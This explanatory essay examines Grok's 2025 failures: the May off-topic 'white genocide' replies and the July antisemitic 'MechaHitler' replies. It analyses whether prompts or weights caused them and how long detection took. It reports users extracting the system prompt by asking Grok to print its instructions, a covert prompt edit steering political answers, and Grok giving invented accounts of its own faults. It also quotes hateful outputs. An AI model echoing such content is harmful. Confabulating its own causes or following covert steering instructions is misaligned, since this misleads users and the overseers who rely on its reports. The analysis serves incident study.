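# Grok's 2025 prompt failures and what their fast detection says about faults in model weights

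## How a chatbot's behaviour is set, and how detection time is counted

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence. It launched in November 2023. On Musk's social network X, users can type "@grok" in a post to get a public reply. In May 2025 the @grok account brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and in July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". People on X noticed both within hours, and xAI blamed instructions and code around the model, not the model itself. Whether this speed suggests that people would also quickly find a fault that training had put into the model depends on how much of a reply comes from the model rather than from everything around it, and on which interval "within hours" refers to.

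### What goes into a reply

Suppose someone posts a photograph of a lighthouse captioned "tallest in Europe", and a stranger replies, "@grok is this true?" The question can't be understood without the post it refers to. Before the model runs, ordinary software, the surrounding code, detects the tag, fetches the posts above the question and assembles one long text for the model to continue.

The code puts the system prompt, the operator's instructions for every conversation, at the top of that text. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, and TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* cites a few lines in which xAI told the model that it is "extremely skeptical" and that search results are not its own beliefs.

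Posts and search results come next. On its help page for Grok, X says the chatbot can decide whether to search public posts and the web before answering. For the lighthouse question, a search might return an encyclopedia entry, a list of tall lighthouses and some posts by people arguing about the list. All of it goes into the same text as the question.

The software uses the model's weights only at this stage. Weights are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model answers. xAI's first model, Grok-1, had 314 billion of them (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, *Grok in the Wild*). The model uses its weights to calculate a probability for each possible next word or word fragment in a text. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The code then posts the answer under the stranger's question, often in fewer than 450 characters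 (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The median wait was 2.68 minutes in a sample of 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026, *Asking Grok*).

Suppose the chatbot calls the lighthouse a water tower. The weights might hold a false association because the training data mislabelled the building. The system prompt might contain a badly worded instruction about doubting captions. The code might have fetched the wrong thread, or a search might have turned up a joke that the model repeated as fact. A reader who sees only the reply can't tell which is the cause.

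Search results spoiled some answers from Grok 4, the model xAI released on 9 July 2025. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and took its answer from the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI fixed this by adding an instruction, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" for questions about Grok's identity.

### How developers change each part, and undo the change

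The system prompt is easy to change. When an operator edits a line, the next request runs under the new version, and putting the old line back undoes the edit. In February 2025, users found that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Czopek, xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied that an employee had pushed the change and that xAI had reverted it once users pointed it out.

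Instructions also come in separable pieces, which helps with diagnosis. After the July incident xAI's staff ran ablations: they took pieces of the input away and checked whether the bad replies went with them. They ended up blaming three lines. (The web page *Groks instructies* reproduces xAI's full statement.)

Faults in the surrounding code are harder to diagnose, partly because engineers first have to find the faulty path and partly because outsiders can't read the code. In July, according to xAI, an update "upstream of the @grok bot" appended old instructions to the model's input. The company, now listed as SpaceXAI on the code-hosting site GitHub, publishes prompt templates there for both the chat assistant and the @grok bot. But Willison searched the history of those files for one of the lines xAI had blamed and didn't find it. He noted that xAI updated the files by hand, a process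 he thought clearly inadequate. So anyone who relied on the published prompt in July didn't see everything the model was given.

xAI doesn't write the posts and search results, but it can change which ones the code fetches or the model's instructions for interpreting them.

A developer can't remove a fault from a model's weights by deleting a line, because training spreads what it teaches across an enormous number of values. The developer has two main options. The first is further training, which means collecting examples, running the training and testing the new version. xAI said in its statement that it evaluates a new model on its own, then connects it to the @grok software and tests the combination, including with red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. The second option is a rollback, in which the developer replaces the current version with an earlier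 one. This can be nearly as fast as editing a prompt if the earlier version is still available, but it only removes faults introduced since that version, not those that both versions learned from the same training data.

A prompt-level fault is one that goes away when the developer changes the system prompt or the surrounding code but not the weights. A weight-level fault is one that training put into the weights. It either persists under ordinary prompts or appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called a trigger.

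### Why "prompt or weights" can be a false choice

The distinction between prompt and weights is more useful for classifying repairs than causes. One of the lines xAI blamed in July told the model to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to reflect them in its response. That line didn't mention Hitler, so it could lead to praise of Hitler only if the thread had a tone to match and the model's weights allowed it to write sentences in that tone.

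Suppose the thread in the lighthouse example has turned into an exchange of insults, and the system prompt tells the model to match the tone. The model replies with an insult. The same model would answer politely without the instruction, and a different model trained to decline to insult people would answer politely even with it. The insult therefore required both the instruction and those particular weights. People will tend to name the instruction as the cause because it's what somebody changed recently.

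xAI reasoned this way about July. It called the root cause "independent of the underlying language model" and added that the trouble had affected no other service running on its models. That second fact, if accurate, is decent evidence that the bad replies needed the added text. It leaves open whether other weights would have responded to the same text in the same way. Musk himself gave a rather different account on 12 July, in a post that appears in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*. He had spent several hours on the system prompt, he wrote, "but there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", and he pointed to a coming model as the remedy. The experts Czopek consulted also thought that training and instructions had both likely played a role.

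There is some evidence that the tendency existed outside the July incident. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic toxicity classifier over @grok replies from March to early October 2025. It flagged 366 of them, or 0.09%, and three annotators then read every flagged case. Users had typically asked the bot for a foul-mouthed persona, or had sworn at it and received a reply in the same register. This suggests that an instruction to match the user's tone would amplify an existing tendency, though it isn't clean evidence about the weights, because each of those replies was also generated under some system prompt.

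Grok 4 shows the reverse pattern. Soon after its release, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. Willison read the system prompt and concluded that it probably wasn't the cause, because no line told the model to consider Musk's views. xAI still fixed the problem by adding an instruction that asked the model for its own reasoned perspective. By the definition above, this is a prompt-level fault, because changing the prompt fixed it. But the disposition presumably stayed in the weights, and the behaviour could return if someone removed the line. The term "prompt-level" therefore describes how a developer can fix a failure more than where the failure came from.

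### The points on the clock

"Found within hours" can refer to several different intervals. In a hypothetical case, a developer updates the code behind a chatbot on a Monday morning, and the update garbles answers about lighthouses, which few people ask about.

| Point | Time | Hours since the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the fault: the update goes live | Monday 09:00 | 0 |
| First faulty output | Wednesday 21:00 | 60 |
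| First public report that something is wrong | Thursday 02:00 | 65 |
| Developer's acknowledgement | Thursday 08:00 | 71 |
| End of the behaviour: the developer switches the bot off | Thursday 11:00 | 74 |
| Cause identified | Friday 15:00 | 102 |
| Lasting fix: the bot returns with corrected code | Next Tuesday 09:00 | 192 |

Detection and response can look fast or slow depending on which interval is counted. The first user report came five hours after the first bad answer, and the developer acknowledged the problem in six hours and stopped it in nine. But the fault was live for more than three days, and the proper repair took eight days.

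Two of these intervals matter most for the question about weights. Detection time, here 65 hours, runs from the start of the fault to the first report that identifies it as a fault. Repair time, here nine hours, runs from that report to the end of the faulty behaviour. Their sum is the time the fault was live, which is the figure companies tend to quote. The "16 hrs" in xAI's July statement is such a total rather than a detection time, since it runs from the update to the moment xAI disabled @grok.

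A fault counts as detected only when someone identifies it as a fault, so a person who screenshots an odd reply because it's funny hasn't detected anything yet. How soon a reader realises that an odd reply is a fault depends on the fault. A conspicuous fault is one that an ordinary reader recognises as wrong from a single output, such as a paragraph about South Africa in answer to a question about a baseball player's pay. A slight bias in how a chatbot describes two political parties isn't conspicuous, because nobody can see it without comparing many answers.

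The start of a fault is often the last date anyone can establish. Outsiders see the chatbot's replies, so they count from the earliest bad reply they know of. The true start becomes known once the developer has identified the cause, usually from the developer's own records. A fault in the weights exists from the end of training, but the public can't find it until the model is released, so detection time could be counted from either date. Release is the fairer starting point for a comparison with Grok, though it leaves out any time the developer had to look for the fault beforehand.

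### Why @grok was so easy to observe

Most chatbots answer one person in private. The developer holds the logs, and outsiders see only what users choose to share. @grok answers in public, usually in other people's conversations. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 79.8% of requests were replies within existing threads. Anyone reading the thread can see the question and answer together, link to them, or ask the same question and compare the answers.

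A typical Grok reply had few viewers. The median reply in that sample got 44 impressions and no likes. Mei and colleagues sampled exchanges from August to November 2025 and found that half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, although the posts at the top of those threads had a median of 39,304 views. Bobek and colleagues suggest that Grok may function more as a private resource than as a public intervention.

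Volume makes up for the small audiences. Mei and colleagues counted about 13,000 replies an hour on average, with a mean of 147 views each, which works out at roughly 1.9 million views for each hour's output. If a bad instruction spoiled just 1% of replies, that would still be around 130 bad replies an hour, each going to a user who knew what they had asked. The witnesses would mostly be different people, too, since 76.8% of the users in the earlier sample called on Grok only once. (The hourly figures date from after xAI opened @grok to all users in August 2025, so the numbers for May and July may well have been lower.)

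Public replies also leave evidence. Czopek's account of the July posts draws on screenshots of replies that had since disappeared from X. Researchers with no access to xAI's logs have built large collections. Migliarini and colleagues gathered 1,098,394 posts from 182,707 threads, and *Fact-check?* (2026) recovered Grok's time-stamped replies to 36,053 queries from January and February 2026. These collections are incomplete. Mei and colleagues could retrieve only 85% of their replies again after 48 hours, partly because users had deleted posts, and Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have removed the worst replies before anyone collected them. The collections could therefore easily lack the first faulty output of an incident.

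Users could sometimes find the cause of a fault as well as its effects. In February 2025 they asked Grok to show its "thought process", and the output included the instruction about Musk and Trump. Grok could repeat the instruction because the system prompt is text in the model's input, but it couldn't repeat its weights.

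## The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

### The instruction users found in February

The February instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" came to light on 23 February 2025, when an X user who goes by Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of it. His post, reproduced in Latin Times (2025), placed the line in the part of the prompt that handles search results. Extracting it took no special skill, since according to eWeek a user asked Grok who the biggest disinformation spreader on X was and told it to print all the instructions it followed in finding sources. VentureBeat adds that Walls briefly got Grok to criticise both men anyway, so the line did not fully block such criticism even while it was in force.

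In posts that Fortune (2025) quotes, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin wrote that the employee who made the change had come from OpenAI, hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and hadn't asked anyone for confirmation. He said Musk wasn't involved. He also presented the discovery as evidence that the system worked, since xAI left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do. None of these posts includes the date of the edit, so we don't know how long the February change took to detect, but Babuschkin confirmed it on the same day as Walls's screenshots.

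Grok had previously named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that its answers to the same questions stayed softer after xAI removed the line, and that tests in April still didn't produce the earlier criticism, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning (further training on a small set of new examples) or some other hidden control. Different search results might also have softened the answers. Babuschkin answered a call for more openness about such controls with "Good point". One screenshot had been enough for users to expose the explicit line, but establishing the softer tone took comparisons across weeks, and its cause is still unclear.

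### 14 May on the clock

According to xAI, the May failure began at "approximately 3:15 AM PST" on Wednesday 14 May, when someone changed the prompt of the @grok bot. California was on daylight time, so Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* converts this to 6:15 AM Eastern, which is 10:15 UTC. If xAI meant standard time, the change came an hour later and every interval in the last column is an hour shorter.

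| Event | Pacific | Eastern | UTC | Time since the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change to the prompt | Wed 03:15 | Wed 06:15 | Wed 10:15 | 0 |
| Earliest public report with a known time | Wed 10:29 | Wed 13:29 | Wed 17:29 | 7 h 14 min |
| Press notes that replies are disappearing | Wed 15:45 | Wed 18:45 | Wed 22:45 | 12 h 30 min |
| Press reports normal answers and no word from xAI | Thu 08:08 | Thu 11:08 | Thu 15:08 | 28 h 53 min |
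| xAI's statement, at the latest | Thu 21:50 | Fri 00:50 | Fri 04:50 | 42 h 35 min |

The earliest report comes from Aric Toler, an investigative journalist at the New York Times. He had been reading the page that collects Grok's replies, and he wrote that the bot "can't stop talking about white genocide in South Africa". VentureBeat says he attached four screenshots. X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID number, and the ID in the link that Hip-Hop Wired gives corresponds to 17:29 UTC. A CNBC report published by NBC DFW, *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025), also says users noticed on Wednesday afternoon. Somebody may well have complained before Toler did, so detection took at most 7 hours and 14 minutes if xAI's starting time is right. The delay may be partly because the change went live while most of America was asleep.

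xAI's starting time has one challenger. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Short-Circuits With ‘White Genocide’ Rants* has the replies beginning on Tuesday, which would stretch the detection time to as much as 37 hours. But it relies on a review by NBC News, and the Tuesday in that review looks like the start of the period NBC searched. A reworded copy of the original, NBC News Clone's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok brings up South African 'white genocide' claims*, mentions more than 20 off-topic replies "since Tuesday" and dates only one of them, to Wednesday. There was also an innocent reason for Grok to discuss South Africa on Tuesday. Musk had shared a video of roadside crosses that supposedly stood for murdered white farmers, and many people asked the bot whether the claim was true. xAI's time is therefore the likelier one, though only xAI has the logs that could prove it.

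Journalists could check Toler's report themselves. Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About ‘White Genocide’* describes a test in which a staff member wrote "@grok is this true?" under a comedy writer's old photograph of his puppy and received a paragraph about farm murders. CNBC reproduced the behaviour from several accounts.

It is harder to establish when the behaviour ended. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* says that Grok had calmed down a few hours after it began, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives a similar figure. Both must be counting from when people noticed, because xAI dates the change to the early morning and the replies continued through the afternoon. Toler announced that X had "fixed it", according to PinkNews' *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot loses it*, which doesn't give the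 time. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) dates the fixes to Wednesday, which ended in California 13 and a half hours after Toler's post. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, found the problem gone by late Thursday morning in New York. The repair therefore probably took a few hours from Toler's post, and at most about 13 and a half, or 21 hours and 39 minutes if the AP has the day wrong. Counted from the change, the fault was live for more than 7 hours and probably less than 21.

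By 6:45 PM Eastern on Wednesday, someone had deleted Gizmodo's puppy reply and many others. The deletions limit what anyone can now count. They don't show when the fault was fixed, since a company can delete old replies while the bot is still producing new ones. Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) mentions a flurry of screenshots that its reporters couldn't immediately verify.

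xAI took much longer to explain the fault than users took to find it. In the statement's opening, which VentureBeat quotes, the company described an incident "yesterday", so it was writing on Thursday. Nolan and Smith had received no answer by 11:08 that morning, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) carries a time of 4:50 AM UTC on Friday. That puts the statement between 29 and 42 and a half hours after the change, and most likely towards the end of that range, since Gizmodo says it came out on Thursday night.

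### Why readers didn't need to know about South Africa

When a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered correctly, then abruptly added a paragraph about farm attacks and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer". A baseball podcast's account asked for statistics on the Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson. Grok gave a figure for his season, then wrote "Regarding the South African context" and several sentences on whether courts treat the song as incitement. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, heard about the odd replies and posted a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" Grok told her that the claim of white genocide was highly controversial.

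These replies were easy to recognize as wrong because they didn't address the question. Everyone reading the thread could see that the user had asked about HBO, and they didn't need an opinion on South African crime statistics to notice that Grok had answered something else.

Where the replies appeared was much more striking than what they said. In most of the quoted replies, Grok called the claim contested, mentioned courts and police figures that contradict it, and then suggested that mainstream sources might be hiding something. It ended its reply under the puppy photograph by calling the truth "unclear". Under a question about South African farms, the same text would have read like a slightly evasive fact-check. A reader could have detected the slant only by knowing the subject or by remembering Grok's earlier answers. In March, for instance, it had written that no trustworthy sources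 backed Musk's claim. Even that comparison might not have revealed the slant that day, because when the user who had asked the March question repeated it on Wednesday, Grok again answered that there was no credible evidence.

Golbeck thought that someone had hard-coded the answer and made a mistake, so that Grok gave it far more often than intended. If she was right, a more careful version of the same edit would have affected only questions about South Africa and might have lasted longer than seven hours. Platformer similarly argued at the time that the edit was almost certain to be exposed because the replies were so irrelevant, and that later interventions could be subtler.

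The fault didn't affect every reply. Gizmodo got normal answers when it asked about a famous joke post on candle prices and about an article in *Time*. According to the NBC copy, most of Grok's replies over those days didn't mention South Africa. The count of more than 20 bad replies is presumably too low, given the deletions, and the true share is unknown. A partial fault like this is still easy to find, because a single reply about farm murders under a dog photograph proves that something is wrong, however many other replies are normal.

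### What was changed, and where

xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". It didn't name the person responsible or quote the text. Gizmodo suspected Musk but conceded that it had no proof.

xAI had an interest in blaming a rogue edit, but its explanation is more credible because outside experts had pointed to the system prompt before the company's statement came out. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that xAI seemed to be putting a block of text about South Africa in front of whatever people asked. He argued that a subtler change to the weights would take much longer and would affect only relevant questions. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt, but he offered two alternatives. One was a bad round of fine-tuning, in which a model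 overfits and applies a newly learned pattern everywhere. The other was something like "Golden Gate Claude", a 2024 demonstration in which the AI company Anthropic amplified the internal features that represented the Golden Gate Bridge in its chatbot, which then recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10.

Riedl's alternatives weaken Guzdial's argument from irrelevance, since both could make a model produce off-topic replies without any instruction. The argument from speed is also weakened, because a sudden start and end fit a prompt edit but could also result from a developer swapping one set of weights for another. Preparing new weights is the slow part, and outsiders couldn't see when anyone had started that work. Guzdial reasonably inferred haste from how clumsy the result was, without measuring how long the change took.

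The similarity of the replies is better evidence. Golbeck pointed out that chatbot answers normally vary, whereas these kept returning to nearly identical points. The quoted examples support her observation, since the song, the farm attacks and the courts recur in replies to unrelated questions. A shared block of text in the input would produce this pattern, although heavy overfitting might too. The pattern, xAI's admission and the February precedent together make added text by far the most likely cause.

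It's less clear what the text was and where it entered. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, shared a conversation in which Grok produced what it called its verbatim system prompt. Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* quotes the alleged wording, which told Grok to accept the narrative of white genocide as real, acknowledge the complexity of the issue and reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated". Such an instruction would explain why Grok raised the subject in unrelated replies, but it fits the content of those replies less well, because they mostly declined to accept the narrative. The instruction could still be real, since Riedl had noted that models can respond unpredictably to hidden instructions that conflict with others. Tufekci warned that Grok might have made the text up.

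Colin Fraser, a data scientist who works on trust and safety at Meta, thought that Grok had pieced together a plausible instruction from the available evidence and that the real change was elsewhere. He proposed that a separate model, which users never see, searches X and the web and writes a "Post Analysis" that the surrounding code inserts into Grok's input. If someone had instructed that model to focus on white genocide, Grok would have received a South African analysis of a baseball post while its own system prompt contained nothing unusual. Fraser's evidence was that several of Grok's replies mentioned a "Post Analysis".

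One of the odder replies fits his theory fairly well. Replying to a landscape photograph captioned "where is this?", Grok wrote that the image was "likely not tied to South Africa's farm attack debate" and then moved on to "the broader topic implied", though nothing visible in the thread implied that topic. A model might plausibly write this way if it was given a note about farm attacks along with the photograph, or if it had an instruction about them at the top of its input.

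xAI's phrase "the Grok response bot's prompt" could cover either version. Both would be prompt-level faults. The difference matters more to anyone trying to find the cause from outside, since a user who extracted the system prompt would see Tufekci's instruction but not Fraser's.

### Grok's explanations of itself

Many people asked Grok what had happened and got incompatible answers. On Wednesday it told CNBC that it appeared to have been instructed to address the topic, and suggested "a deliberate adjustment in my programming or training data". By Thursday morning it was telling CNBC that it hadn't been programmed to promote any such ideology. According to Nolan and Smith's report in Fortune, Grok told the magazine that its creators at xAI had explicitly directed it to accept the narrative as real. When the X user Tumi Sole asked, Grok's answer appeared to blame both a glitch and xAI's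 training it to respond to the topic in a certain way, according to Engadget's *Grok gave X users its opinion on ‘white genocide’ in South Africa* (2025).

Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’* (2025) reports Grok's most technical explanation, which was that a fine-tuning update in May had over-weighted the embeddings for the topic (the lists of numbers with which a model represents words and ideas). Grok added that xAI had fixed the bug late on 14 May by "rebalancing embeddings and tightening triggers". xAI's own statement contradicts this account, and no other evidence supports it. If it were true, the May failure would be a fault in the model's weights rather than in the prompt.

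Grok can't inspect its own weights and has no record of its training or access to the company's deployment records, so it could not determine what caused the incident. It can search X, and the replies CNBC received cited users' posts and news reports about it. VentureBeat reproduces a longer confession in which Grok supported the claim about Musk's influence with another user's post, which it dated 17:57 on 14 May. For the controversy over the replies, it cited an *Indian Express* article, which it dated 25 March, seven weeks before the replies began. Grok found users' speculation about the cause and repeated it in the first person, and screenshots of the result circulated as a confession.

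Thursday's explanations are also doubtful because xAI had apparently removed the faulty text by then, so Grok couldn't have been reading it even if it had been in the system prompt the day before.

Asking Grok for its instructions had worked in February, but the screenshot became evidence only when Babuschkin confirmed the line. Without such confirmation, an investigator can't tell from a single fluent answer to a leading question whether Grok is repeating an instruction or guessing at one. The investigator could have asked for the instructions in many fresh conversations while the fault was live, with search switched off, and checked whether the wording was the same each time. Identical text would point to something in the input.

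### What xAI promised

xAI announced three measures with its statement, which IT-Online sets out almost in full. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change and comment on it. It would add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review, because someone had circumvented the existing process. And it would set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

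In February an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone, and in May someone could still do so. Either xAI hadn't closed the gap, or it had introduced a review that people could bypass. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders only if the harmful text is in the published files, and on Fraser's theory it wouldn't have been. By setting up a monitoring team, xAI admitted that journalists and users had been doing this work, and the team would probably shorten repair times. All three measures dealt with the text around the model and with its answers, as one would expect from a company that considered the model itself sound.

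### Doubts about the Holocaust

On Thursday 15 May, after the South African replies had apparently stopped, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. It answered around six million, citing historical records and mainstream sources, but said it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence", since "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It also condemned the genocide unequivocally. The Independent (2025), which credits Rolling Stone with the first report, notes that the US State Department's definition of Holocaust denial includes gross minimisation of the number of victims.

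This reply was on topic and contained the right number, so a hurried reader could have missed what was wrong with it. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) reports that another user questioned Grok about it the next day, and SAN's *Musk’s Grok caps off a tumultuous May* (2025) says Grok tried to correct it more than 24 hours after posting it. That is slower than on Wednesday, although the comparison isn't quite fair, because there were far fewer such replies to notice.

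Grok's correction attributed the reply to the unauthorized change of 14 May, which had supposedly caused Grok to question mainstream narratives. The Express Tribune (2025) notes that the correction still claimed there was "academic debate on exact figures". Futurism (2025) quotes another answer in which Grok described its response as "nuanced, not skeptical". These self-explanations are also unreliable. The Decoder reported that, as of 19 May, xAI hadn't clarified whether the reply was related to the change.

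The dates make that explanation doubtful. If xAI restored the old prompt on Wednesday, the unauthorized text was gone by Thursday, when Grok questioned the death toll. Perhaps the restoration was incomplete, or reached some parts of the system late. The Decoder suggested the reply might be a side effect of the manipulated prompt, which had reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives in general. That report depends on Grok's own account of its instructions.

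The prompt that xAI published is a simpler possible explanation. In the version on GitHub that Thursday, xAI told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical" and did "not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". A model following those instructions literally could well express doubts about a figure it had just attributed to mainstream sources. Grok's replies on Wednesday showed the same attitude when they mentioned being sceptical of both sides. On this reading, the unauthorized edit made Grok bring up South Africa, while the suspicious tone came from instructions that xAI had approved and that remained after the edit was removed. No public test separated the effects of the two. The Decoder reported that by 21 May Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources, but didn't say what had changed.

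## The antisemitic replies of July 2025

### The weekend before

On the morning of 4 July 2025, Musk wrote on X that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference, but he didn't say what had changed. Ha (2025), in *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'*, reported that Musk had earlier promised to retrain Grok because its training data contained "far too much garbage", and had asked X users for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true. Czopek found that people had sent him claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had killed millions. It's not clear whether xAI had trained Grok on any of this material by July.

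On Saturday 5 July, according to Fast Company's *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (2025), Grok explained to a user why films are hard to enjoy "once you know", and listed anti-white stereotypes and forced diversity among the reasons. Another user asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood, and Grok answered that Jewish executives dominated the leadership of the major studios. By Sunday, Ha had put that answer in a headline. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* says that Gizmodo covered the thread the same day. On Monday, in a post reproduced by MobileSyrup (2025), Grok acknowledged a "heated debate" about its answer and stood by its claims about Hollywood. Grok had taken the opposite position in June, when, eWeek notes, it wrote that claims of "Jewish control" were antisemitic.

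xAI edited @grok's system prompt over the same weekend. The new version told the model to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) dates the edit to Sunday. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* also has the instruction in place by 6 July. But Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI, put the change on Monday when he spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) for *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*. eWeek mentions several edits between Sunday and Tuesday, so these accounts may simply refer to different ones.

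If the Sunday date is right, Grok gave its first Hollywood answer a day before the edit. The live prompt may have changed before the public copy did, since xAI updated the public files by hand, or something else may have already shifted Grok's answers. Either way, the code update that xAI later blamed can't have caused that answer, because it went live late on Monday night.

### Tuesday 8 July

The worst replies began after a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg called children who died in the Texas floods "future fascists". When a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot, it named her as Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say". "Every damn time" comes from an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. As far as anyone can tell, the woman had no connection to the account. NPR found a TikTok video from 2021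 that looked like the source of the screenshot. Several users told Grok that it had the wrong person, and according to CBS News it admitted the error but continued to talk about Steinberg, sometimes in the same conversation.

Andrew Torba, who founded the far-right social network Gab, noticed the replies and wrote "Incredible things are happening". Someone asked under his post which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", meaning Jews, and Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question". When asked why Hitler would be effective, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. Neo-Nazi accounts got Grok to recommend a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape stories. It also insulted politicians in other languages. Poland announced that it would report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok.

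The name "MechaHitler" comes from the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *No Grok No*, published the day after the replies, that a user had tricked Grok into using the name by offering it a choice between "MechaHitler" and "Gigajew". He considered this a weak excuse because Grok had gone on to praise its choice as "efficient, unyielding and engineered for maximum based output".

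Screenshots don't show how common such replies were. Mowshowitz grants that people cherry-picked the examples and often engineered them. If each attempt had a 1% chance of producing something outrageous, a user who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A count is more useful. In a letter to Musk dated 21 July (U.S. Senate, 2025), fourteen senators and two members of the House of Representatives wrote that Grok had repeated, over 100 times in an hour, a trope that neo-Nazis use to dehumanise Jews. They didn't explain how they had counted or name the trope, though "every damn time" seems the most likely candidate.

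The trope appeared in a little under 1% of @grok's replies if it was then writing about 13,000 an hour, the rate that Mei and colleagues measured later in the year. The rate in July was probably lower, so the share was probably higher. It's quite possible that most people who used Grok that day got an ordinary answer, while a hundred others each hour got one that anybody could recognise as antisemitic.

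### How long it took

X or xAI was deleting replies while Grok was still writing new ones. When a user showed Grok a screenshot of the Hitler reply, Grok called it a sarcastic jab at a troll and said the "spicy line" was gone, according to Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update*. At about 6 PM Eastern, Grok was describing its posts as an error "from an earlier model iteration". xAI disabled the bot a few minutes later. NPR observed that Grok stopped giving text answers and produced only images for a while, then stopped producing those too.

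At around 7 PM, xAI wrote on the Grok account that it was removing the posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". It did not explain the cause until the night of 11 to 12 July, when it apologised for "horrific behavior" and published a technical account, *Update on where has @grok been* (2025). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) says the apology appeared late on Friday.

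| Event | Pacific time | Relative to the code update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Musk announces an improved Grok | Fri 4 July, morning | More than 3 days before |
| Grok's first Hollywood answer | Sat 5 July | 2 to 3 days before |
| Press reports the "Jewish executives" answer | Sun 6 July | 1 to 2 days before |
| Code update goes live | Mon 7 July, about 23:00 | 0 |
| xAI's staff see bad replies | Tue 8 July, morning | 13 hours at most |
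| xAI disables @grok | Tue 8 July, about 15:13 | 16 h 13 min |
| xAI's first statement | Tue 8 July, about 16:00 | About 17 hours |
| Apology and explanation | Late Fri 11 July | About 4 days |

The 16 hours in xAI's apology, which most reports repeated, cover detection and repair together.

The time to the first public report was shorter, but nobody has established by how much. PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025) reproduces an X post of 8 July reporting that Grok was praising Hitler "unprompted", but doesn't give the time of day. Torba may have been earlier, but he was enjoying the replies and didn't report them as a fault. xAI says it "observed undesired responses" that morning. If that means morning in Pacific time, xAI found the fault no more than 13 hours after the update. On Tuesday it had written of "being made aware of the content",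 which sounds more like a tip from users. The only firm limit on the time of the first public report is the shutdown, since people were complaining to Grok while it could still answer them. As in May, the change went live while most Americans were asleep.

The Hitler replies may not have been widely known by mid-morning in New York. Quiroz-Gutierrez published a report on users' complaints about Grok at 10:53 AM Eastern, nearly nine hours after the update. He covered its new criticism of Democrats, whose election it had called "detrimental", but did not mention Hitler or Steinberg.

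xAI's staff took at least three hours to switch the bot off after they saw the replies. The company says it did so because of "increased abusive usage", which suggests that it first tried to handle the problem with the bot still running. It publicly explained what had happened more than three days after the shutdown, about four days after the update. In May, the explanation had come less than two days after the change.

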